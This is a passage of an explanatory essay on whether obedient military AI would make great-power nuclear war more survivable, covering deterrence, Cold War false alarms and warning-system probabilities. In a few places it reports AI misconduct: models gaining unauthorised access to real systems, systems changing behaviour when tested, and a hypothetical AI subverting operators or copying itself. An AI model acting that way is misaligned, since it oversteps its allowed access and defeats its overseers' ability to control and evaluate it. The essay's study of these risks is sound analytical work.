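# Would aligned AI make great-power war more or less survivable?

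## What does the question mean, and what must be known first?

Great-power war is direct fighting between the armed forces of leading states, today nuclear-armed ones such as the United States, China and Russia. Those armed forces are adopting artificial intelligence. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026) says militaries will want it to recognise patterns in data, coordinate people and machines, advise commanders, and run vehicles without crews.

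Many people worry that AI systems will pursue goals other than the ones their makers intended, which researchers call the alignment problem. Suppose engineers solve it, so that every system reliably does what the state that owns it wants. A war between great powers might then be more or less likely to end in catastrophe. Some analysts expect the risk to rise, because fighting would speed up and one side might learn to find the other's hidden missiles. Others expect leaders to get earlier warning and better advice, and to have more control over their own forces.

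### What "aligned" covers

Aligned AI means AI that reliably does what its principal intends. The principal is the person or institution the system serves, here usually a government or a military command. Paul Christiano's *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018) gives a well-known but weaker definition, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Such an AI may still misunderstand an instruction or fail to foresee a side effect, which Christiano counts as gaps in knowledge, not in alignment. For example, an AI that buys apples for an operator who prefers oranges is still aligned in his sense if it believed the operator likes apples.

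"Reliably does" rules out the apples, but it doesn't mean the system is always right. Warning software may be aligned with a government's wish to know whether missiles are on their way and still get the answer wrong. Horowitz points out that engineers would have to train such software on simulated attacks, because there are few real ones to learn from.

The definition also doesn't require the system to be good. If a president means to order a nuclear strike on a city, an aligned system passes the order on. A system with moral limits of its own might refuse, which might prevent a massacre but might also lead an enemy to doubt that retaliation would come. Writers use "alignment" for both kinds of system, which causes confusion. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about powerful AI, notes that the word often refers to behaviour in line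 with a written set of instructions, such as a model spec (a developer's document on how its model should behave). A spec can contain prohibitions that bind the user, so a commercial model might be perfectly aligned with the company that wrote its spec and still refuse a general's request. Here, the principal is the general's government, and an aligned system does what that government wants.

Saying that an AI is aligned with "the government" is still ambiguous, because a president, a defence ministry and a submarine captain can want different things. An AI that obeys the captain may be disobeying the president. Aligned AI gives political leaders firm control over a war only if the AI at every level of command is aligned with them.

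### Obedient systems on two hostile sides

If one state intends to seize an island and another intends to stop it, giving both sides perfectly obedient AI does not resolve the conflict. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) argues more generally that AI agents well aligned with their users should be expected to both cooperate and compete, much as people do. The paper says AI could help settle disputes by searching through more possible compromises, monitoring agreements or mediating. But the interests that drive a conflict also give each party a reason to use AI to get ahead of the other, and handing decisions to AI agents could make conflicts arise faster and on a larger scale.

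A further problem can arise even if nobody wants a fight. Two states might each tell an obedient system to keep their missiles safe from a surprise attack. Each system recommends moving the mobile launchers out of their garrisons. Each side's satellites then detect the other's launchers on the road, which is also what preparation for an attack would look like, so each side takes a further precaution. Both systems have obeyed, yet the two governments are now closer to war. Strategists call this inadvertent escalation, a rise in violence caused by deliberate acts whose effect on the enemy nobody foresaw. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) uses game theory to explain why this happens. When several parties react to one another, there may be several stable outcomes, and choices that are sensible individually are not guaranteed to produce a sensible result together.

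*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes an extreme case in which a war between AI systems leaves an environment where humanity cannot survive. If warring teams built the two systems, the paper treats the pair as a single misaligned AI. This helps show that assuming each machine is aligned with its owner leaves out the relations between owners, including war.

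Alignment removes one cause of war, an AI system that starts or widens a fight against its owner's wishes. It leaves the older causes in place, including those covered by bargaining theory, which political scientists use to explain why states fight when both would have been better off with a deal.

### Three factors

It helps to split the danger into parts:

expected nuclear deaths per year = (chance of a great-power war in a year) × (chance that the war turns nuclear) × (deaths if it does)

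Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of war is 1% a year, the chance that it turns nuclear is 10%, and a nuclear war kills 1 billion people. Multiplying these gives 1 million expected deaths a year. Suppose also that AI halves the chance that a war turns nuclear by giving leaders better control in wartime, but doubles the chance of war by making them readier to fight.

| Invented numbers | Chance of war per year | Chance it turns nuclear | Deaths if it does | Expected nuclear deaths per year | Expected nuclear deaths per war |
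| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before | 1% | 10% | 1 billion | 1 million | 100 million |
| After | 2% | 5% | 1 billion | 1 million | 50 million |

In both rows, the total chance of nuclear war is 0.1% a year, or roughly one in ten over a century.

However, the last column, which is the one "survivable" refers to, has halved. A war is survivable if it stays short of mass nuclear use, or if it leaves most people alive and societies working. Survivability therefore concerns only the second and third factors, which cover what happens once a war has begun. Aligned AI could make great-power war more survivable and still leave everyone in as much danger as before, or more.

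This crude sum leaves out people who die in a war that stays conventional. If such a war killed 10 million (again an invented number), it would add 90,000 expected deaths a year in the first row and 190,000 in the second, so the trade in the table is slightly worse than even. The third factor also averages over very different wars, from a few warheads at sea to thousands on cities, and published estimates of it vary widely.

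More seriously, the factors aren't independent. Fear of nuclear war helps keep the first factor low. A leader who believes that a war would stay limited, or that most of the population would survive it, has less reason to avoid it. An argument that AI lowers one factor is therefore incomplete unless it also considers the effect on the other two. Even the direction of some of these effects is unknown. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) calls it "genuinely open" whether AI-driven acceleration would raise the probability of great-power war.

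### The working parts of deterrence

Most arguments about the second factor rely on a few Cold War ideas. The most important is the second strike, a retaliatory nuclear attack by forces that survived the enemy's first strike. These forces are usually submarines and mobile land-based launchers, because they are hard to find. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) summarises the reasoning that if both sides can retaliate, neither can win a nuclear war and so neither should start one.

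This produces crisis stability, a condition in which neither side in a crisis gains by striking first. Horowitz describes a stable situation as one in which war can still happen, but only if someone deliberately chooses it. In that situation, two governments that both want to avoid war feel no pressure to strike first.

A counterforce attack is aimed at the enemy's nuclear weapons and their command, not at cities. A government that doubts its missiles would survive the first half hour of such an attack is under pressure to fire them early.

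One answer to that fear is launch on warning, which means firing when sensors report an incoming attack, before it lands. The enemy can then no longer hope to destroy the missiles in their silos, but a great deal depends on the sensors being right and on a decision that a leader has to make within minutes. Another answer is pre-delegation, in which a leader authorizes lower commanders in advance to fire. Horowitz regards both postures as less stable and thinks faster conventional warfare could tempt states to adopt them. He predicts that the more confident a state is in its second strike, the less likely it is to put AI to dangerous uses in its nuclear forces. This is plausible but so far theoretical, and he says it is too early for evidence on how AI affects nuclear stability.

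The escalation ladder describes how a conflict gets worse. The low rungs are threats and troop movements, the middle ones are conventional fighting, and the top ones are nuclear use, from a single weapon up to an all-out exchange. The ladder is somewhat misleading because states can skip rungs and disagree about which rung they are on. Suppose one side bombs a communications centre to slow down the enemy's tanks, but the centre also carries orders to the enemy's missiles. The attacker thinks it has fought a conventional battle, while the defender may think a nuclear first strike has begun. Horowitz notes that this mixing of conventional and nuclear command systems complicates his own fairly reassuring account of how states plan for conventional defeat.

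Nuclear command and control consists of the people, sensors, communications and procedures that states use to warn of nuclear attack and to order or withhold the use of nuclear weapons. Satellites detect the heat of a launch, and radars track what follows. Analysts and computers judge whether the signals are real. A leader with the authority to order a strike consults advisers. If the leader orders one, communication links carry the order to crews, who check its codes before acting on it. Anna Miskelley, in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk*, writes that the system must make sure that authorised orders take effect and must prevent accidental or unauthorised use. These duties conflict because a safeguard against a false order can also delay a true one.

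Horowitz dates much of the automation in nuclear command to the 1960s. In the American system for sending launch orders, for instance, a human had to start the process, and machines then delivered the order to commanders in the field. AI therefore changes which steps people still perform and how much they rely on software when they perform them. The questions an aligned system raises depend on its task, such as how accurately it analyses radar data or who can give the orders it transmits.

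### How safe is the assumption?

The assumption that states will have obedient AI is a large one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher best known for arguing that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, attacked it in the comments under a forum post, *AI and the Probability of Conflict*. The post considered how rival states would behave if one of them were about to build an artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system at least as capable as humans at all tasks) that it would fully control. It tentatively concluded that this would not greatly increase the probability of conflict.

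Yudkowsky replied that the post assumed both that an AGI does whatever its operator wants and that everybody else believes it does. He thought the second assumption was realistic but the first was very false. In his scenario, operators can do limited things with the software in reasonable safety, but the probability of destroying the world rises along an S-shaped curve as they run it with more computing power. Warnings may appear along the way, such as crude attempts by the system to subvert its operators or copy itself elsewhere. The programmers patch the system until the warnings stop and then continue, because they fear that a rival with a stolen copy of the code will go further if they don't. Someone estimates the added risk at 5%, and someone else decides to accept it to keep up in the race.

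The author answered that this objection concerned unaligned AI, and that estimating the total danger also requires considering a world with aligned AI, which the forum had paid little attention to. Yudkowsky then restated the objection more strongly. He wrote that in the plausible scenarios for aligned AGI, the system stays aligned only when its operators keep its power within certain bounds, and that this is one of the most important facts about how an arms race would go. The author conceded the point and agreed that the post had distinguished too sharply between aligned and unaligned systems.

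Yudkowsky seems to be right about the most powerful systems. A government that is losing a war has a strong reason to push its AI past the safe bound, so alignment could fail just when the question matters most. His objection is much weaker for the narrower software that most of the debate about nuclear risk is about. A program that sorts radar signals or ranks options for a staff officer may never come near the bound. The author's exercise is useful either way, because a danger that appears even when every machine obeys is unlikely to go away when some of them don't.

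The most detailed public evidence on how well anyone can currently show that an AI system is aligned concerns commercial models, not military ones. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a *Risk Report* (2026) that rated the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in its previous rating, according to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). METR, a group that evaluates AI models, then examined that part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and they judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".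 The review was fairly light and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

An AI system that behaves well in a test may not behave well in real use. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that the most advanced systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes change their behaviour. Anthropic lists the same concern among the limitations of its own report.

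A model can also mistake a real situation for a test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the open internet. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Its first search, through about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four cases. Armed forces rehearse for war constantly, so software that can't reliably tell an exercise from an operation would suit them poorly.

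This doesn't mean that present models are generally disobedient. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about later ones. METR's reasoning supports the same worry. If the risk is low mainly because models can't yet do enough, that reason won't hold for the more capable models a military buyer would be paying for.

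## Would obedient machines have stopped past nuclear near-misses?

Critics of obedient military AI often cite a few incidents in which nuclear war seemed close and someone held back. They argue that a machine doing that person's job would have followed its instructions, perhaps with catastrophic results. But in most of these incidents, it is less clear than popular accounts suggest what the instructions were or whether anyone disobeyed them.

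### A submarine near Cuba, 1962

Four Soviet diesel submarines sailed for Cuba on 1 October 1962, each carrying one nuclear-armed torpedo. By 27 October, at the height of the Cuban Missile Crisis, American ships and aircraft were pursuing one of them, B-59, and dropping small explosive charges to signal it to surface. The Americans didn't know about the nuclear torpedo.

The captain, Valentin Savitsky, had limited authority to use the torpedo. Material from a 2002 Havana conference, which Daily Kos (2003) reposted, describes orders allowing him to use it if the submarine was "hulled", meaning the Americans had blown a hole in it. Peace News, a British pacifist paper, reports that he also needed the consent of the two other senior officers on board.

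Accounts of what happened next differ. The National Security Archive (2022), a research group that publishes declassified documents, gives the version of Ryurik Ketov, who commanded another of the four submarines. B-59 had run down its batteries and had to surface at night. Savitsky climbed to the conning tower and met searchlights, aircraft 20 or 30 metres overhead and cannon fire. He concluded that war had begun, ordered an urgent dive and called for the nuclear torpedo. But a signalling officer and his equipment were blocking the narrow stairway, so Savitsky couldn't get below quickly. Vasily Arkhipov, the brigade's chief of staff, was still on the tower and saw that the Americans were signalling, not attacking. He called Savitsky back and calmed him down, and the order never reached the officer in charge of the torpedo.

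Vadim Orlov, who led the radio-intercept team on B-59, said the outburst came before the submarine surfaced. In his account, published in Mozgovoi's *The Cuban Samba of the Quartet of Foxtrots* (2002), Savitsky said "we will die but we will sink them all", then controlled his anger, consulted Arkhipov and the political officer, and decided to surface.

Several recollections therefore support the claim that a frightened captain came close to using a nuclear weapon, but the evidence that Arkhipov vetoed him is weaker. Neither Orlov nor Ketov witnessed the exchange on the tower. Arkhipov did, but in his only known public account, a talk in 1997, he avoided the nuclear question and left out his own part. The submarine commanders had tried to suppress the story for almost 40 years.

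Besides the torpedoes, Soviet forces had other small nuclear weapons in the area, the short-range Luna and FKR missiles on Cuba. General Nikolai Beloborodov commanded all the nuclear warheads on the island. He and the commander of the missile division later wrote reports that the National Security Archive reads as a pointed condemnation of the Soviet General Staff's planning. American forces were preparing to invade. If they had invaded, decisions about these weapons might have come up during a battle far from Moscow.

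### False alarms in America, 1979 and 1980

The later cases concern warning systems. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, collected data from satellites and radars and passed its analysis to other command posts. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three types of conference call for assessing suspicious signals. The first connected duty officers at the four main command posts. If they couldn't dismiss the threat, the second brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third brought in the president, and no one had ever convened it.

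The least famous of these alarms may be the most useful for thinking about obedience. At 4 a.m. on 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast indicated with "high confidence" that a submarine had launched a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military assistant, was listening to the call. Odom (1979) wrote in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* that the duty officer "technically" should have raised the alarm to a higher level, which would have brought in the national security adviser and the defence secretary. The officer considered this but, with no second radar confirming the track and the predicted time of impact passing, decided against it.

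Odom's *Causes of False Warning of SLBM Launch* (1979) reports that two days later, investigators still didn't know the cause, and a falling space object seemed less likely than before. Hart and Goldwater nevertheless attributed the alarm to a rocket body falling out of orbit.

On 9 November 1979, a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live display. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the episode to President Carter in a memo included in Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles approaching, while the radars, which were working normally, detected none. Brown wrote that officials noticed such discrepancies within a minute and judged the threat false in under six minutes. According to a headline on a later National Security Archive posting, which is hard to reconcile with Brown's account, NORAD concluded that an "attack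 was underway" eight minutes after its screens showed 1,400 missiles. Brown was trying to reassure the president, so his version deserves some suspicion.

The best-known detail of these alarms is a 3 a.m. telephone call. According to Robert Gates, later defence secretary, Odom woke the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, to report 250 Soviet missiles, then rang again to report 2,200. A minute before Brzezinski meant to ring Carter, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The date of the call is uncertain. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) places it in November 1979, while Podvig's *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) links it to the alarm of 3 June 1980.

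That false alarm came from a faulty chip costing less than 50 cents. NORAD constantly sent the other command posts a test message in the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with twos. At about 2:26 a.m. a screen at Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers, showed two incoming missiles, and 18 seconds later it showed 200. Staff there called NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Even so, within about two minutes the duty controller had sent the bomber crews to their aircraft with orders to start the engines.

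Hart and Goldwater report that his instructions required him to alert the bombers on "any indication" of missile attack. The screen cleared, then showed 2,020 missiles of another type. A different screen at the Pentagon showed 220 missiles that had supposedly already landed. The officers there raised the call to the second level even though every command post believed the data were false, so an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The episode lasted 33 minutes.

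NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The false missile warnings recurred on 6 June, and Strategic Air Command again sent its crews to start their engines.

Hart and Goldwater concluded that the human part of the system had worked and that the United States had not been close to nuclear war. Podvig, who specialises in Russian nuclear forces, thinks that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". The officers had direct satellite and radar data showing no attack, yet they gave great weight to a screen of random numbers because their checklists required it. The two judgements are compatible. No one came close to firing a missile, but that was because several further layers of procedure remained, and it had little to do with anyone's defiance.

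### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker south of Moscow that received data from the new Oko warning satellites. An alarm indicated a missile launch from the United States, and four more followed. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think high clouds over a missile base in Montana had reflected sunlight straight into a satellite's sensors.

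Petrov judged that the alarm was false because it showed only five missiles, and he expected the United States to open a war with a massive attack. According to RAND's account, which appears in the World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war*, his technicians also couldn't find the missiles on radar or by telescope, although the computer rated the warning as highly reliable.

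Forden and colleagues note that the bunker was meant to validate satellite warnings before forwarding them, so Petrov was doing his job, though people often describe what he did as disobedience. He did come under pressure, and he believed investigators later tried to make him a scapegoat. Sweeney reports that he also told the BBC that any of his fellow officers would have reported an attack.

Such a report probably would not have started a war by itself. Several higher headquarters stood between the bunker and the leadership, and Soviet forces planned to retaliate only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Petrov made a good call, but calling him "the man who saved the world" probably overstates its importance.

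In the Norwegian case, officers passed the warning all the way up to the president. On 25 January 1995, a Russian radar detected a research rocket that looked like an American Trident missile (Wright, 2015, *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*). According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*, the alert reached a general on duty, who decided to pass it up to the country's leaders. One reason may have been fear that even a lone missile could disable Russian electronics with an electromagnetic pulse. The alert activated President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase. Yeltsin and his commanders tracked the rocket until its flight ended and took no action.

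Accounts of the danger vary widely. Wright writes that the launch led Russia to prepare a nuclear attack. According to the Nuclear Museum, James Woolsey, a former CIA director, told Congress that there had been "some sort of alert, not a full strategic alert". Russia Matters' *In the Thick of It* cites a Russian newspaper report that officers at the warning station quickly saw that the rocket posed no threat, and a suggestion that Yeltsin may have mentioned the briefcase deliberately, to impress the West.

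Petrov seems to have concluded from the small number of missiles that the alarm was false, whereas the Russian general seems to have thought that even one missile might be the start of a larger attack. Petrov's rule of thumb happened to be right in 1983, but if a government built it into a machine, any enemy who learned of it would know how to attack unnoticed.

### The letter and the intention

An AI could be obedient in at least two ways, by following procedure as written or by serving its commanders' goals, which presumably include not starting a war by mistake. These two kinds of AI would have behaved differently in the near-misses, and the one that follows procedure is not always more dangerous.

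| Incident | What the rules asked for | A machine that follows the rules | A machine that serves the purpose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B-59, 1962 | No nuclear torpedo unless the hull is holed and other officers agree | Withholds the torpedo | Withholds it, provided it can tell signals from an attack |
| West Coast radar, 1979 | Raise the call to a higher level | Wakes senior officials | Waits briefly for a second radar |
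| Faulty chip, 1980 | Alert the bombers on any indication of attack | Starts the engines, faster than people did | Compares the screen with the sensors first |
| Petrov, 1983 | Validate satellite warnings | Depends on the test that its designers chose | Reports strong doubt, if it can allow for sunlight |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Apparently left to the duty general | Unclear | Passes the alert on, with the uncertainty stated |

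If the reports of the orders Savitsky had been given are right, a machine that followed them would have been safer on B-59 than the captain was. In the radar case, the officer's departure from procedure spared everyone a few frightening minutes, though Odom thought the data were too uncertain for the president to have decided anything with confidence. The rules did not call for firing anything in either of the American cases in the table.

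False alerts still matter because the other side may notice them. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter that the November 1979 alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Reporters asked Pentagon officials whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, in a chain reaction. According to the National Security Archive, one official could only hope that Soviet safeguards were as good as American ones. Two machines that promptly obey the instruction "alert on any indication" could produce that chain reaction faster than tired officers could.

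Serving the intention sounds better, but commanders have more than one intention. They want no mistaken war, and they also don't want to lose their bombers on the ground. Let *p* be the probability that an attack is real, *M* the harm from failing to act on a real one, and *F* the harm from acting on a false one. Acting is then worthwhile when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*

If failing to move the bombers in a real attack would be 1,000 times as bad as starting their engines for nothing, the crews should start them whenever *p* is above about 0.1%. Hart and Goldwater defended the June alerts in roughly this way, as prudent steps that left further decisions to senior leaders. For launching missiles, *F* is enormous. Even if a mistaken launch were no worse than missing a real attack, *p* would have to exceed 50% to justify launching, and a country whose submarines can retaliate later has good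 reason to require a much higher *p*.

So an intention-serving machine needs somebody to set *M* and *F*, which is a political judgement, and a good estimate of *p*. The historical record is an unreliable guide to *p*. From January 1979 to June 1980, American command posts held 147 conference calls about detections that might have threatened North America, and none was an attack. A machine that learned only from that record would treat every alarm as false. It would have done very well on all the nights described here, but it would miss a real attack.

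After the false warnings of June 1980, the Americans revised their rules to match their intentions more closely. Under most conditions, the duty officer at Strategic Air Command now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct feed from the sensors before alerting the bombers. NORAD's talking paper, *3/6 June False Indications*, lists a similar change. A machine could follow this simple rule without having to infer what its commander wanted, but people wrote it only after the old one had failed.

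### Reluctance as a safeguard

The argument from human disobedience applies beyond these cases, because leaders can be mistaken, drunk or malicious. Their orders pass through many people, each of whom can hesitate, ask for confirmation or refuse. If obedient machines replace these people, they will carry out the orders without those checks. Horowitz similarly argues that a country that completely trusted its warning software might remove its watch officers, leaving nobody to catch an error as Petrov did. Even the Soviet Perimeter system, a semi-automatic means of retaliating if the leadership had been killed, relied on a few officers in a bunker for the last step.

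The argument is serious, but the famous cases support only part of it. In those cases, people doubted data, and one officer probably calmed another down, but nobody refused a valid order to launch nuclear weapons. The cases are good evidence for keeping independent judgement in the chain of command, but only weak evidence that crews would disobey a president.

Human refusal is a valuable safeguard to the extent that people refuse mistaken orders more often than legitimate ones. Suppose, for illustration, that an order needs five people to act and each has an independent 10% chance of refusing. The chance that all five comply is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so a mistaken order would fail about 41% of the time. But if they can't tell that it is mistaken, a legitimate order to retaliate would fail just as often, which would weaken deterrence. A person in a bunker or a submarine may have very little information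 to tell the two apart.

Nuclear planners call this tension, between carrying out every authorised order and preventing any other use, the always/never problem. Human discretion can stop a mistaken order from above, but it also makes an unauthorised act from below harder to prevent. B-59 illustrates both effects, since Savitsky and Arkhipov were both exercising human discretion. If a system aligned with Moscow had controlled the torpedo, Savitsky's panic would have mattered much less. A system aligned with the captain might have armed the torpedo while he was still stuck at the top of the stairs.

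Horowitz thinks armed forces have their own reasons to be careful about automating nuclear weapons. They want weapons that work and full control over the most destructive ones, and leaders dislike losing options when a conflict might escalate. He also points out that tired, angry or undertrained people make fatal mistakes. The armed forces' caution makes wholesale replacement of nuclear crews less likely, but it is less reassuring when the leader is the problem, because firmer control then gives the leader exactly what they want.

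### Only the crises that ended well

All of this evidence comes from crises that did not end in nuclear war. If one had, it would count as a human failure, but there might be no one left to study it, so the record makes people look reliable whether or not they are.

Even without that bias, the sample is tiny. The cases above make six successes in six attempts, counting both June alarms as one. By a standard statistical test, at the 95% level, that record is compatible with a failure rate as high as 39% per incident. Selection also distorts the record, because if every failure left no survivors, historians would see only successes whatever the failure rate. The effect is smaller for these cases, since many people would have survived a single nuclear torpedo in the Atlantic. Still, the fact that people have always stopped it so far is weaker evidence than it seems.

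The known cases are also unrepresentative of the close calls that happened. Before June 1980, NORAD kept no records of false data from its own computers, though its spokesmen thought such errors occurred two or three times a year. The public record is richest for the United States and depends elsewhere on veterans' memories. It also favours cases in which someone is credited with averting disaster. After 1983, as Forden and colleagues describe, the Soviet Union added a satellite with a different viewing angle, and engineers changed the hardware and software to filter out rare reflections. If these changes have since prevented a false alarm, there would be no officer to interview about it.

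### Should military AI be able to refuse?

One response is to build reluctance into the machines, for instance by using commercial models whose developers have trained them to decline certain military requests. Unlike Arkhipov, the developer's staff would decide in advance, without knowing the circumstances, and every copy of the model would refuse in the same situations. An enemy who discovered what made the model refuse could try to recreate those conditions during an attack. Human crews vary, so an enemy can't count on all of them failing to respond. Built-in refusals also raise the question of who gave a company the authority to overrule an elected government, though people who fear what a government might do with perfect obedience may see that check as the reason to build them in.

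A more modest design would leave the decision with people but require the machine to slow them down. Before passing on an order or an alarm, it would have to display any evidence against it and get a second officer's confirmation. This would have helped in June 1980, when the contrary evidence was already on a neighbouring screen. It would do little to stop a determined leader. Agahi (2026) adds in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that software may detect a launch well and still lack the political context needed to judge whether it is a threat. Petrov relied largely on that kind of context.

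The US defence department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review promised to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's nuclear decisions. Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, likewise ranks human control above finishing a task. On B-59, a machine that followed this ranking would have stopped preparing the torpedo as soon as Savitsky changed his mind. But the ranking alone doesn't settle what the machine should have done before then, when Savitsky wanted to use the torpedo and Arkhipov did not.

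## Can AI give leaders better warning and advice in a crisis?

The simplest argument that AI could make crises safer is that it could catch false alarms. When a faulty chip caused one in June 1980, software that compared the screen with the sensors would have caught the mismatch at once. More ambitious arguments are that AI could predict what an enemy will do next or find a settlement that both governments could accept.

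### Comparing the sensors

Agahi gives several examples of what warning software might do. In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing a program for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or check for odd readings that suggest a broken sensor.

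Faster warning might also help. Horowitz argues that software which recognises a launch sooner would give leaders more time to think, making a snap judgement less likely. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024), from the Washington think tank CNAS, likewise predicts that better warning will reduce nuclear risk if governments introduce it properly.

Herbert Lin, a Stanford cyber security researcher, is warier. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), he writes that an AI combining all the early-warning data would "almost certainly" have interpreted the false alarm of November 1979 as a real attack. Someone had loaded a training tape into a live computer, and a realistic tape contains all the sensor data that an attack would produce. The AI would have needed information from another source to recognise the mistake.

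This is right for an AI that takes its data from the corrupted computer. But according to Harold Brown, the radars detected nothing, so an AI connected directly to them would have had the same evidence as the officials who dismissed the alarm. In this case, the AI's data source matters more than its intelligence. An enemy who can feed false signals to the sensors could still fool either AI.

### The chance that an alarm is real

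Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attack comes on one day in a million. A warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once every 27 years. In a million days there will be about 100 false alarms and one real attack, so an alarm is only about 1% likely to be real. In general,

chance that an alarm is real = *p* × *d* / (*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*)

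where *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, *d* is the share of attacks that the system detects, and *f* is the chance of a false alarm on a day without an attack.

If engineers made false alarms a hundred times rarer, so that they also occurred on one day in a million, an alarm would be about 50% likely to be real.

One way to reduce false alarms is to require two sensors to agree. If each gives a false alarm once in 10,000 days and they fail independently, both will do so on the same day only once in 100 million days. But sensors often share software, computers or weather. If just one false alarm in a hundred has a cause that affects both sensors, joint false alarms will occur about once in a million days. Requiring agreement would then make false alarms 100 times rarer, rather than 10,000 times.

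*p* also changes. In a severe crisis, leaders might put the chance of an attack on any given day at one in 1,000.

| Signal | Chance it is real if *p* is one in a million | Chance it is real if *p* is one in 1,000 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alarm from the original system | 1% | 91% |
| Alarm from the improved system | 50% | 99.9% |
| Alarm from one original sensor while a second, independent one detects nothing | 0.01% | 9% |

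The bottom row is the best argument for AI in early warning. Even in a severe crisis, if a second sensor detects nothing, the probability that the attack is real falls from 91% to 9%. Software could make this comparison every time. People can make it without AI, but in 1980 they gave it too little weight.

The middle row is more worrying. False alarms are a hundred times rarer, but leaders have more reason to believe each one. Suppose they would have launched missiles in response to 5% of the old system's false alarms and would launch in response to 50% of the new one's. Mistaken launches would still fall by 90%. But if leaders distrusted the old system so much that they would have acted on only 0.2% of its false alarms, mistaken launches would become two and a half times as common under the new one.

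The better system is therefore safer unless it makes leaders more than a hundred times as likely to act on a false alarm. An increase that large is possible if the chance was tiny to begin with, and it may have been, since nobody came close to firing a missile in any of the American false alarms. Much depends on whether leaders feel they must act before the missiles land, which they need not do if they trust their submarines to survive an attack.

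### Forecasting without past cases

These sums use an invented *p* because nobody knows the real one. AI systems have become good at estimating the probability of many other events. *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (AFP, 2026) reports that AI systems took the top two places in September's Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest open to people and machines. No AI had won it before. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Ben Wilson, 2026) describes a separate comparison in which ten professional forecasters led the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025.

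Those contests consist of many questions whose answers become known within months, so the organisers can check whether events that a system rates at 10% happen about a tenth of the time. Nobody can check a forecast of nuclear attack in this way. No nuclear-armed state has attacked another with nuclear weapons in the roughly 28,000 days since the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. By the usual 95% standard, that record rules out only daily chances of an attack above about one in 9,400. At that chance, an alarm from the original system above would be 51% likely to be real, rather than 1%, and the record is compatible with either figure.

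Engineers have a similar problem with the other two numbers, because they have to estimate *d* from simulated attacks and they measure *f* mostly in peacetime. Chatham House's *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (2025) identifies the difference between peacetime and crisis data as a key challenge. In a crisis, armed forces move launchers, jam radars and perhaps attack satellites, all of which might confuse the software. If false alarms became ten times as common, the 91% in the table would fall to about 50%, but a leader who relied on the peacetime rate would still believe it was 91%.

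The forecasting results are still useful for smaller questions, such as whether the enemy will call up its reservists this week or agree to talks. Officials soon find out whether these forecasts were right. A good record on such questions would give them reason to listen to the system about the enemy's politics, but little reason to trust it on whether a dot on a radar screen is a missile.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

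Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Horowitz describes experiments by Linda Skitka and colleagues in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse on a monitoring task than people without one. They missed events the aid didn't flag, and they followed its advice even when it contradicted their training and other, completely accurate indicators.

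Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, looked for the same tendency in a military task, identifying aircraft. They tested 9,000 members of the public in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. They reasoned that the public was a fair substitute for military personnel because the people who identify aircraft are relatively junior.

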